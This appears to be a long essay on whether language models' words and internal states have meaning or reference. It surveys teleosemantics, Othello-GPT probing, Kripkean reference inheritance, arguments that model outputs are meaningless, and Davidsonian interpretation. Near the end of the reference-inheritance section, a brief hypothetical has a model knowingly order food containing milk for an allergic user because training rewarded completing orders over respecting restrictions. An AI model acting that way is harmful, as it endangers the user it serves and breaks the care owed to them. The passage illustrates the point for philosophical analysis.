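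Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and some pattern of activity in the network makes "Canberra" likely and "Sydney" unlikely. The pattern meets the information condition through a long causal chain. Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, people write atlases and news reports that reflect this, and developers train the model on what they wrote. If Australians had chosen another city, the text would have named that city as the capital and the pattern would favour its name.

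The pattern can meet the selection condition in later training. Judges compare an answer naming Canberra with one naming Sydney and prefer the true one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely. The pattern survives or grows stronger because it carries information about Australia's capital, so carrying this information becomes its function. If an odd prompt later leads the pattern to favour "Sydney", the model has made an error about Australia, not just produced an unusual word. If Australia moved its capital, the model's answer would become false even though the model had not changed.

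There is some evidence that networks contain states like this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes a 2022 study in which Dai and colleagues found individual neurons that helped BERT, an older model, express particular facts. They tried to update or erase facts by editing those neurons. BERT was not trained on people's preferences, which suggests that such states form earlier, during pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument in their 2026 post about the paper requires only that useful states persist through the later training because of the information they carry.

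A bigger problem is that judges have never compared answers about most of the world's rivers and villages, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where developers emphasised accuracy. The states a model uses to answer questions about Canberra might therefore have content while those it uses for an obscure river have none, unless training selected a more general mechanism for recalling geography.

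The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since pretraining is what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having meaningful states. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any.

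### Networks that track a board

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation is often a more efficient way to predict text than memorising descriptions. Their main evidence comes from Othello, a game played on a 64-square board. Players flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, so a single move can change many squares.

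In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), far fewer than a chatbot has. Nobody showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves reliably. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two possible explanations, that the network exploited superficial statistics or that it kept track of the board.

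Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate networks, to read the state of each square from the main network's activity. The probes recovered the whole board. The researchers then altered the activity as if a disc had been flipped, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the network uses the information to predict moves.

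One objection was that these probes might have been powerful enough to work out the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues answered it later that year with linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum of the network's activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that these probes could also recover the board, but only when the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. Editing the activity in these terms also changed the predicted moves as expected. Later work found linear representations of the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

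Othello-GPT seems to meet both conditions. Its activity carries information about the board, and training preserved this activity because it improved the predictions. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed and the moves so far determine the board completely. A sceptic could therefore say that the network represents only a complicated property of the move sequence. Ordinary text does not determine the world in this way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to be enough only in limited domains.

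Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a similar worry about ordinary language. Researchers have found, for example, that a model's internal states for historical events can line up in order of date. Such matches are easy to find and may be coincidences. A state may also match the world only because it matches text that does. Williams argues that a match gives a state content only if the system's use of that match explains its success at some task. The choice of task therefore matters. If the task is to continue text plausibly, matching the text may be enough to explain success, but if it is to give correct dates, the actual dates matter to the explanation.

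### Scenes, cameras and bodies

To see how networks come to connect words to a scene, Wu and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which included notes on what was happening. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing told the network in advance that "horse" in a note had anything to do with "horse" in speech. For each of 100 nouns, they measured the surprisal of the spoken word,

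s = −log P(word | context),

both when the notes mentioned the same thing and when they mentioned one of the other 99. Matching notes made the word less surprising. As training went on, this advantage kept growing while its correlation with how often the two tokens occurred together declined, so co-occurrence can't fully explain it.

They then looked for the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that passed information from the note to the point where the network predicted the word. In a 12-layer network trained for 20,000 steps, they found about seven on average, mostly around layers 7 and 8. Switching these off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the word's typical probability. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. When they used photographs instead of notes, switching off the corresponding heads raised it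 from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little sign of the effect.

In the main experiment the "scene" is text, and Wu and colleagues accept that the result could be described as binding symbols to other symbols. The photographs avoid that objection, but Coelho Mollo and Millière count a connection between words and images as sensorimotor grounding, and this leaves open what the images are about.

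This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They aren't necessary because a model trained only on text can meet both conditions. The paper gives two examples to show that they aren't sufficient. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions, and it isn't clear that this training would make it track anything beyond what the matching requires. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, and the model breaks an instruction like "clean up the spill" into steps that the robot can perform. Since no one trained the model on whether the robot succeeded, connecting it to the robot didn't change what its states are about.

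The verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with the verdict on Othello-GPT. If tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves, tracking whether there is a dog in the picture presumably helps CLIP match captions to images. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that Othello's strict rules make the difference, but they would then need to specify how strict the rules must be.

They are more positive about recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the position of the robot's body and its actions. Some states in these systems survive training because they help the robot act successfully. Cameras and bodies can therefore contribute a lot to reference if the training uses them.

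### Approval, thermostats and lucky copies

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from later training depends on judges rewarding truth. In their simplified example, the judges rank answers only by accuracy. Real judges also reward answers for being clear, friendly or confident, and they can judge accuracy only by what they believe to be true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour internal states that led the model to answer "Sydney". One could then say that the function of these states is to track what judges believe about capitals, not which city is the capital.

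Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a version of this objection, arguing that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas training selects models for using language adequately, and any connection to the world is the human raters' own. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, similarly predicts that feedback from people's preferences should make answers fit a conversation better before it makes them more responsive to the facts.

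The objection is strong when judges rely on their impressions and weaker when they look things up. It is weaker still when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model because its program passes a test. So the case that a model's internal states have content may be stronger for states about code than for states about history or ethics.

Another objection is that the account is too generous. In comments under the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune simple controllers to succeed. A thermostat seems to meet both conditions. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, manufacturers keep the design because it does, and a stuck strip can wrongly indicate that a room is cold. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they hold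 that a state can have content without the system understanding anything, as is the case with the edge-detecting cells. But if a thermostat passes the test, we learn less than we might have hoped when a model passes it.

The account also makes content depend on history. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that this "Swampman" lacks the past that classical teleosemantics requires for content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. They accept that its states would have no content, even though it would give the same answers, and that even brief training would begin to supply some. If they are right, a model's answers and weights are not enough to tell whether its words mean anything, and one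 also needs to know how it was trained.

### Which part of an agent has the content

Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content in a tool-using agent belongs to the underlying model, a planning component, the state of the whole system at a given moment or a loop of tool use over time. They suggest that different parts may get content from different histories. Their reasoning about SayCan suggests that adding a search tool to an already trained model would not change what the model's states are about, but that training the model to search and rewarding it when this led to correct answers might.

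Reynolds asks which errors a system can catch, where the system is the model together with the tools, records and reviewers it is actually using. If Australia moved its capital, a model with a search tool could find out, but the same model working alone could not, however good its grounding. A laboratory instrument and a chatbot might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The reports have the same truth conditions, but checks on the instrument could expose an error, while a chatbot working from text alone may give the figure because such figures are common in lab reports.

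### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, by the physicist Joo Yull Rhee, accepts much of this account but objects to treating reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. People who use "Paris" can identify the city in many ways, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, correct false claims about it and draw conclusions from true ones. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. No two people have the same profile for Paris, but people can talk about the city if their profiles overlap enough.

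Rhee suggests that models inherit parts of such profiles from text, and that training builds them by contrast. Each possible next token v has a score z, which the network converts into a probability p. The gradient of the training error L with respect to that score is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the correct token, and ∂L/∂z = p for every other token.

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a network gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. If the next word in the training text is "France", the gradients for the two words' scores are −0.3 and 0.1, so training raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Texas". A sentence about Paris, Texas would do the opposite. Over many sentences, the network learns which associations belong in which context.

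Rhee's best evidence is a pattern of activity that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The model receives the name as several tokens, so the pattern seems to correspond to the bridge as a whole rather than to "golden", "gate" or "bridge".

Profiles suggest that grounding comes in degrees, since a model can share more or less of a human profile. A graded account fits models' uneven performance better than a yes-or-no one. But Rhee does not say how much overlap is enough. Overlap alone also would not distinguish water from its Twin Earth counterpart, so Rhee still relies on the causal chain from the world through human writing for that distinction.

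### Content that need not be ours

Even if all of this succeeds, it shows only that a model's states are about something. Othello-GPT tracks the same discs as a spectator, but it classifies them as "mine" and "yours", which swap every turn, rather than as black and white. Those labels are easy to translate into colors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a model's other contents may be partly or fully alien, because it may track features that are useful for prediction or reward but that people have no concept of. Reynolds also cites a 2026 argument by Ruyant that models represent which language is appropriate and don't represent the world at all.

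Selection can also leave it unclear what a state is about. Suppose judges reject answers they consider harmful, and training strengthens a state that helps the model avoid such answers. The state might track harm or what the judges would object to. If the two coincided in every answer the judges saw, the history of selection fits both. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about pinning down exact contents, and that a theory of content should be judged by how well it explains what a system does. That standard is reasonable for explaining the model's past successes, but whether the model means what we mean by "harm" depends on which of the two the state tracks. The two would differ if, for example, the model recommended a dangerous dose of a drug and none of the judges knew enough to object.

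## Reference inherited from human speakers

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states and the training that selected them, while other philosophers look to the history of the words. A model learns its words from people whose words already refer to things, and it may inherit that reference too. If so, the word "harm" could refer to harm when a model uses it, even if the model's internal states track only what judges object to.

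### Kripke's chain

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is plainly talking about Einstein, and is wrong about him. On the description view, they would be talking about whoever did invent the bomb.

On Kripke's account, someone first attaches a name to its bearer, as parents do when they name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A speaker at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from another physicist, because the chain leads back to Feynman. Kripke added that each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the previous speaker did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name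 to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

Kripke thought words like "gold" work in much the same way. People attach the word to some samples, and it then applies to anything that is the same substance as those samples. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones and don't need to know what the substance is.

### Joining the chain

In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that language models may be able to join such chains. Ostertag replies to them in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) and retells their main example. Luke reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats it. Gödel proved this, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Giuseppe Peano, even though Luke has read nothing else about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing, because no history connects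 their marks to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model is more like Luke than like the ants, since people had already used the words in its training text to refer to things.

They are less sure whether a model must also intend to use the words as other people do. If it must, they think the intention has to be very slight, roughly to go along with the linguistic community, since most people could not state it if asked. They know of no clear argument that models can or can't have such an intention.

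Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that models can refer with names without having intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states, and separates learning a name from using it later. When a speaker first learns a name, something has to make their use continue other people's. An intention does this in people, and Koch says training does it in models, because developers build them to use words as the training texts do. People use familiar names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker does not intend to depart from earlier use. A system without intentions trivially meets this condition.

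Koch adds that this design rules out cases like the aardvark. That claim is too strong for current chatbots, since a user can tell one that Napoleon is an aardvark and it will talk about the aardvark. Koch's account can accommodate this, because the model is then taking the name from the user, and Koch allows that a model can borrow a name's reference within a conversation. But training then supplies only a default reference, and something about the conversation must determine which chain a given use belongs to.

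Koch extends the argument from names to natural kinds such as water and tigers, and to social kinds such as money. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), accept Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for a narrow class of words but reject the theory behind it. They ask where a model is when it writes "here", and whom it means by "us". They also think that "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts in people's minds, not to things that someone could have pointed to.

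"Harm" does not clearly belong to either group. If injuries, thefts and betrayals have something objective in common, people could have attached the word to a few examples and had it apply to the rest, as with "gold". If what counts as harm depends partly on what speakers care about, the word is more like "democracy", and Koch's argument applies to it less securely.

### Designers, languages and causes

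Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that models' words refer but denies that models join naming chains. He says training treats text only as data about sequences of words, so what the writers meant is irrelevant, as it would be to someone counting how often "and" occurs in Kant. He thinks the reference comes from the designers' intentions. Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the bank's staff, programmers and customers are enough. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's words refer in a similar way, because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences and succeeded.

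Wheeler's case against Koch rests partly on ChatGPT's own description of its training, which is weak evidence. It also assumes that a process can't pass on reference unless it treats text as meaningful, and a photocopier is a counterexample. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), describe a problem with relying on designers' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same output meant something only when it came from the second team's model.

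Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of this debate uses the wrong kind of theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a theory of how mental states get their content, but the question is whether a model's sentences mean anything, which separate theories address. A language exists before any particular speaker uses it, so a model might use its words meaningfully without having contentful mental states. Grindrod borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between taking part in a naming practice and producing one, and argues that models can only take part.

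Cappelen and Dever go furthest, with a strong externalism that does not require intentions. They adapt another idea from Evans, that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Most of what people have written about Peano comes, directly or indirectly, from Peano himself. On their view, a model trained on that writing therefore refers to him when it uses "Peano", even if much of the information is wrong.

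*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, treats such borrowing as a way around the grounding problem. Kripke's speakers also get around it when they use the name "Feynman", since they never met him, but they have seen and handled many other things. Kripke's account leaves open whether a speaker could borrow every word, because none of his speakers did.

### The argument that models mean nothing

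Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject all these views in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Their first example uses the ambiguous word "bat." Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about one. If "bat" meant a cricket bat here, her sentence would be true, but most people would judge that what she said was false. Her intention therefore determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural.

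This shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but not that context settles nothing when there is no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if someone asks a model which mammals can fly and it mentions bats, there is no fact about which sense of "bat" the word has. An externalist can reply that the question determines the sense. Even if it doesn't, "bat" would be ambiguous between two meanings rather than meaningless.

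Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases supports the view that models can inherit reference from human speakers. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and reports that someone said so, without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. What she reports depends on what the speaker meant. They think people rarely speak this way, but a model might normally do so. They reply that deferring to another speaker also requires an intention, as the aardvark case shows.

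Their example of "boot" is meant to extend the premise to words that are not ambiguous within one variety of English. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car. The marks themselves could belong to any number of possible languages, so something must make a given use British English, Canadian English or English at all. They argue that this is the speaker's intention. But Sita can't mean the back of a car by "boot" in Toronto if she has no reason to expect anyone there to understand her.

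Externalists can answer part of this by appealing to history. English speakers' writing helped cause the model's sentence but not the ants' trail, which is why only the sentence is in English. But a model's training text includes both British and Canadian uses of "boot", so the word has both histories when the model uses it. To explain why it means a car's trunk in one reply and footwear in another, an externalist has to appeal to something about the particular use, such as the conversation or the state inside the model that produced the word.

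That makes the second premise matter more. The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are undemanding, and speakers needn't be able to describe them. Sita has one concept for the animal called a "bat" and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts leading her to say the word. They argue that a model has nothing similar, partly because "bat" gets the same vector in either sense. This is true only of the vector that enters the network, before attention adjusts it to the surrounding words. They also object that tokens are often not meaningful units, but a network that receives text in pieces can still respond to whole words, as the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge suggests.

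Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a deeper objection, that a set of vectors is as open to different interpretations as a set of marks. A network of the same design can be trained on proteins, and nothing in its numbers identifies what they stand for. Different states for the two senses of "bat" would therefore not be concepts unless something made them about bats. The information and selection conditions are meant to do this. If they succeed, a state about the animal that leads a model to write "bat" comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. The case for their second premise therefore depends heavily on whether a model's internal states are about anything.

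They raise a similar objection against Cappelen and Dever, that not every effect represents its cause. They add that, on Cappelen and Dever's view, if the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of a model's information about the name "Muhammad", a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to giving each name a single source, but it is weaker if the source can differ between uses, since the information the chatbot uses in that conversation comes from the customer's records.

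If models' words mean nothing, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers in effect pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and that this often leads them to true beliefs. The drawback of this view is that a model's mistakes are not strictly false. In Baggio and Murphy's example, a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna". If "Peano" refers to no one, the sentence is false only as readers interpret it.

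### Water and oxygen

Ostertag disputes a different claim, that a word's history is enough by itself to give it a reference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth because H₂O is the stuff in the word's history here, while XYZ is the stuff in its history on Twin Earth. This explains why our word does not refer to XYZ. But wherever people have used "water" for H₂O, oxygen was present too, as part of the H₂O. The word's history therefore also leads back to oxygen, and cannot explain why "water" does not refer to oxygen.

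Deferring to experts might help, because chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure oxygen, but a speaker would have to defer to the right uses. Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Ostertag doubts that anyone could defer to the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that the simple historical view was supposed to avoid.

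His argument shows that a bare causal history is not enough, but it does less damage to the idea that models inherit reference. The people who established the word "water" presumably meant the liquid in front of them, not one of its ingredients, and a model that takes over the word does not have to determine what it refers to again. His other point is harder for Koch to answer. In Kripke's account, an intention connects every link in the chain, including the last, to the one before. Koch replies that the intention only serves to keep use continuous, so anything else that does this would be enough. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either is true.

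### Copies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald offer the most detailed account of how meaning could pass through a system without intentions. If a page blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Reference is harder to explain in language models because they constantly write new sentences.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program copies the words and reliably preserves the structure. A program that chose words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, but they think that sentence would mean no more than letters the wind had formed in sand. A language model resembles the name-swapping program in that it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible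 text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to statistics, not to meaning. If people had written all the same sentences in a language where the sentences meant very different things, a model trained on them would have ended up with the same weights and outputs. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same copies whatever the words meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. An externalist would expect the model's words in that case to have inherited the other meanings, just as "water" refers to a different liquid on Twin Earth.

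### A name nobody has used before

A model can inherit a word's reference only if someone used the word first. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one in the training text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The problem is harder when a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them, because those parts did not exist before and nobody can have referred to them under any name.

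They consider four places where human intentions might supply the reference:

- Human feedback in later training. They expect that models without this training would do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The designers' intentions. These run into the case of the two teams.
- The user's intentions. The same prompt could come from a random generator, and the new name would still seem to refer.
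- The reader's interpretation. Cappelen and Dever suggest interpreting a system in whatever way would give the reader most knowledge. But suppose a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald say this would solve the problem. They also say that interpretationism gives some reason to believe the model has intentions. On this view, a system has intentions if they explain its behaviour well enough.

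"Marion Starlight" may need less. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, and the words in the description can have inherited references. But most of this description also fits Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, this is probably because something in the model links the name to its information about him, which again looks like an implicit intention.

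Current agents face the problem in ordinary work. A coding agent may create a file, name it, and later report that the file contains an error. The agent can open and change the file, so its own actions, and not only what people have written, connect the name to the file. Inheritance could explain how most of a model's words refer, but it doesn't explain names like these.

### Shared reference and different conduct

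If a model inherits a word's reference from people, the word refers to the same things for both. Koch concludes that the names and kind terms models use refer to the same things as ours. A model's poor use of a word does not count against this, since Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms.

The claim that models inherit reference from human speakers needs two qualifications. First, reference can change without anyone intending it, as Evans objected to Kripke. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. If enough people copied a model's misuse of a word, the word's reference might change in a similar way. Second, a model inherits words from several communities at once. In Britain, to table a proposal is to put it forward for discussion, but in the United States it is to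 postpone it. A model has both uses available, and shares the user's meaning only if it is using the word as the user does.

A chain of communication can pass on what "milk" refers to without passing on the ability to recognise milk in a list of ingredients, or any tendency to avoid it when asked. Suppose someone with a milk allergy asks a model to order food that contains no milk, and the model agrees. If the model has inherited the word, its "milk" refers to milk. It could still order a protein bar that lists casein as an ingredient, because it failed to connect casein with milk. Or it could make the connection and order the bar anyway, because its training had rewarded completing orders more than respecting restrictions.

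## Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

A word's history can determine what it refers to without revealing what the speaker means by it. In 1960 Quine asked how a listener could find that out with no dictionary and no idea what the speaker believes. Davidson, Quine's former student, developed the question in the 1970s. Both thought the answer would show what meaning is as well as how to discover it. People learn to speak from what others say and do around them, so Quine and Davidson reasoned that an observer who saw enough of this could discover whatever there is to know about what words mean.

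### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs by, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" when rabbits and other animals pass and watches whether people agree. If they always agree when there is a rabbit and never when there is only an owl, the whole sentence seems to match "Lo, a rabbit".

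The word "gavagai" is harder to translate. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. People whose word meant "rabbit part" would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions as people whose word meant "rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes an obvious remedy, which is for the linguist to point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that the word means a whole rabbit. But the linguist must first translate the phrase for "is the same as", and that phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". If it does, speakers who talk about rabbit parts will also say yes.

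Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things the word refers to. He thought facts about meaning had to be facts about how people are disposed to behave, and the linguist could know all of those, so the problem was not just a lack of evidence. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we have settled on a theory of nature, we treat the facts about trees as settled too, but rival translations would still fit everything in the theory. Someone who thinks that what happens inside a speaker's head also bears on meaning can reject this reply, because it assumes that only dispositions to behave matter.

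Quine accepted that people translate successfully all the time. He advised translators to suspect a translation, rather than the speaker, when it has the speaker saying silly things. The name "principle of charity" comes from Neil Wilson, who used it for a similar rule in 1959.

### Stating when sentences are true

A translation manual only pairs sentences with sentences, so, like Harnad's Chinese dictionary, it could leave a reader not knowing what any of them means. Davidson wanted a theory that connects a speaker's sentences to the world by stating when each of them is true:

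When a speaker says "Es regnet", the sentence is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

Davidson called the task of finding such a theory from scratch radical interpretation. A language has endlessly many sentences, so the theory can't list them all. It has to derive the truth conditions of each sentence from a limited stock of words and rules. Davidson borrowed this method from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had worked it out for formal languages. For example, if "Schnee" refers to snow and "ist weiss" is true of white things, then "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

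Knowing when a sentence is true is not always enough to know what it means. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct, though useless, to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson answered that a theory that implies this will give wrong results for other sentences. If it takes "Schnee" to refer to grass, for example, it will count "Das ist Schnee" as false when someone says it while pointing at snow.

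Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, describes a harder case of a kind critics raised in 1976. Suppose that, according to a theory, the French sentence "Marie dort" is true if and only if Marie is sleeping and the earth moves. The earth always moves, so no observation of Marie will count against this theory, yet the sentence is not about the earth. Davidson required the theory to hold as a law, which means it must also be right about what people would say in circumstances that never arise. That might rule out the clause about the earth, but one could instead add "and 2 + 2 = 4", which is true in all circumstances. Ludwig concludes that the requirement does not guarantee that a theory gives the meanings of sentences.

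Davidson also changed the evidence for interpretation. He matched sentences to objects and events in the world, such as rabbits and rain, whereas Quine had matched them to patterns of sensory stimulation. He also allowed the interpreter to start from knowing which sentences a speaker holds true. An interpreter can often tell that a stranger holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, much as we can tell that two people are agreeing in a language we don't speak.

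### How charity breaks the circle

Which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the person believes. Suppose a man at a window says "Es regnet" while it is raining. He might mean that it is raining and have seen the rain, or he might mean that it is snowing and have mistaken the rain for snow. We could work out either his meaning or his belief if we knew the other, but an interpreter starts out knowing neither.

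Davidson's way out was to make an assumption about belief and use it to work out meaning. The interpreter assumes that, about what is plainly in front of them, speakers believe what the interpreter would believe in their place. If the man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining and not otherwise, the interpreter takes him to believe that it is raining, and so takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. This assumption is the core of Davidson's principle of charity, which has two parts:

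- Coherence. The speaker's beliefs are largely consistent, and the speaker reasons more or less logically.
- Correspondence. The speaker is largely right about their surroundings, and their simplest beliefs are about the things that normally cause them.

Coherence helps the interpreter identify words with meanings like "and" and "not". For instance, if people regularly accept a sentence both with and without some extra word, that word probably doesn't mean "not". Correspondence then connects simple sentences to things like rain and goats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that correspondence applies most strongly to remarks about what is in view. Someone who talks about distant stars or the causes of a disease can be reasonably wrong in many more ways.

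Both parts include the word "largely" because people make mistakes. The interpreter can attribute a false belief to the speaker when the error is explicable, meaning that someone in the speaker's position might well have made it.

An invented example shows how these pieces work together. An interpreter is visiting a woman who keeps goats and dogs, some black and some white. The woman points at animals and makes ten remarks, all of which she holds true. They contain only four words: "miko", "sanu", "ret" and "bal". She begins with "miko ret", said of a black goat. One word presumably means "goat" and the other "black", but the interpreter can't tell which is which, and so draws up two dictionaries:

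| Word | Animal-first dictionary | Colour-first dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "miko" | goat | black |
| "sanu" | dog | white |
| "ret" | black | goat |
| "bal" | white | dog |

Over the ten remarks, the two dictionaries do very differently:

| Remark | What she pointed at | Times | Animal-first | Colour-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "miko ret" | a black goat | 2 | "black goat", true | "black goat", true |
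| "sanu bal" | a white dog | 2 | "white dog", true | "white dog", true |
| "miko bal" | a white goat | 3 | "white goat", true | "black dog", false |
| "sanu ret" | a black dog | 2 | "black dog", true | "white goat", false |
| "sanu ret" | a black goat at dusk | 1 | "black dog", false | "white goat", false |

The animal-first dictionary makes nine of the remarks true, and the colour-first dictionary makes four true. The kinds of mistake matter as well as the number. On the animal-first dictionary, the woman's only mistake was to take a black goat for a black dog in bad light, which anyone might do. On the colour-first dictionary, she made five mistakes in daylight. Her mistake at dusk was also strange, because bad light doesn't make a black goat look white.

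The interpreter could make all ten remarks true by translating "sanu" as "dog, or goat seen at dusk". Charity does not favour this translation, because it gives the woman a bizarre concept to save her from an ordinary mistake. The interpreter can also test it by seeing whether she corrects herself. If she walks up to the animal while it is still dusk, takes back "sanu ret" and says "miko ret" instead, this makes sense if she has just realised that the animal is a goat, but on the new translation she had nothing to take back.

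In practice, an interpreter guesses at some of a speaker's beliefs, uses them to assign meanings to the speaker's words, and then uses those meanings to revise the guesses. Any of these guesses may turn out wrong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson did not think evidence could overturn the principle of charity itself. He thought that if an interpreter could find no consistency or truth in what someone said, there would be no reason to think the person was saying anything.

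### Whether most beliefs must be true

Davidson drew a striking conclusion from this, that most of any speaker's beliefs must be true. His argument went roughly as follows:

- If people mean things and believe things, an interpreter could in principle discover what.
- An interpreter can do this only by finding that they are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards.
- So any speaker must agree with any successful interpreter about most ordinary matters.

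Davidson supported the second step by arguing that even a false belief needs many true ones around it. The woman who mistakes the animal at dusk for a dog must know a good deal about dogs, or there would be no reason to say that her belief is about dogs. In 1975 he asked how sure we can be that some ancient people believed the earth was flat, and whether they were thinking about the earth if they did not believe it was a large body circling a hot star. Kripke's account of reference suggests that they were, however wrong they were about it. Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing for words like "goat", which people apply to things they can see, than for words they learn from others.

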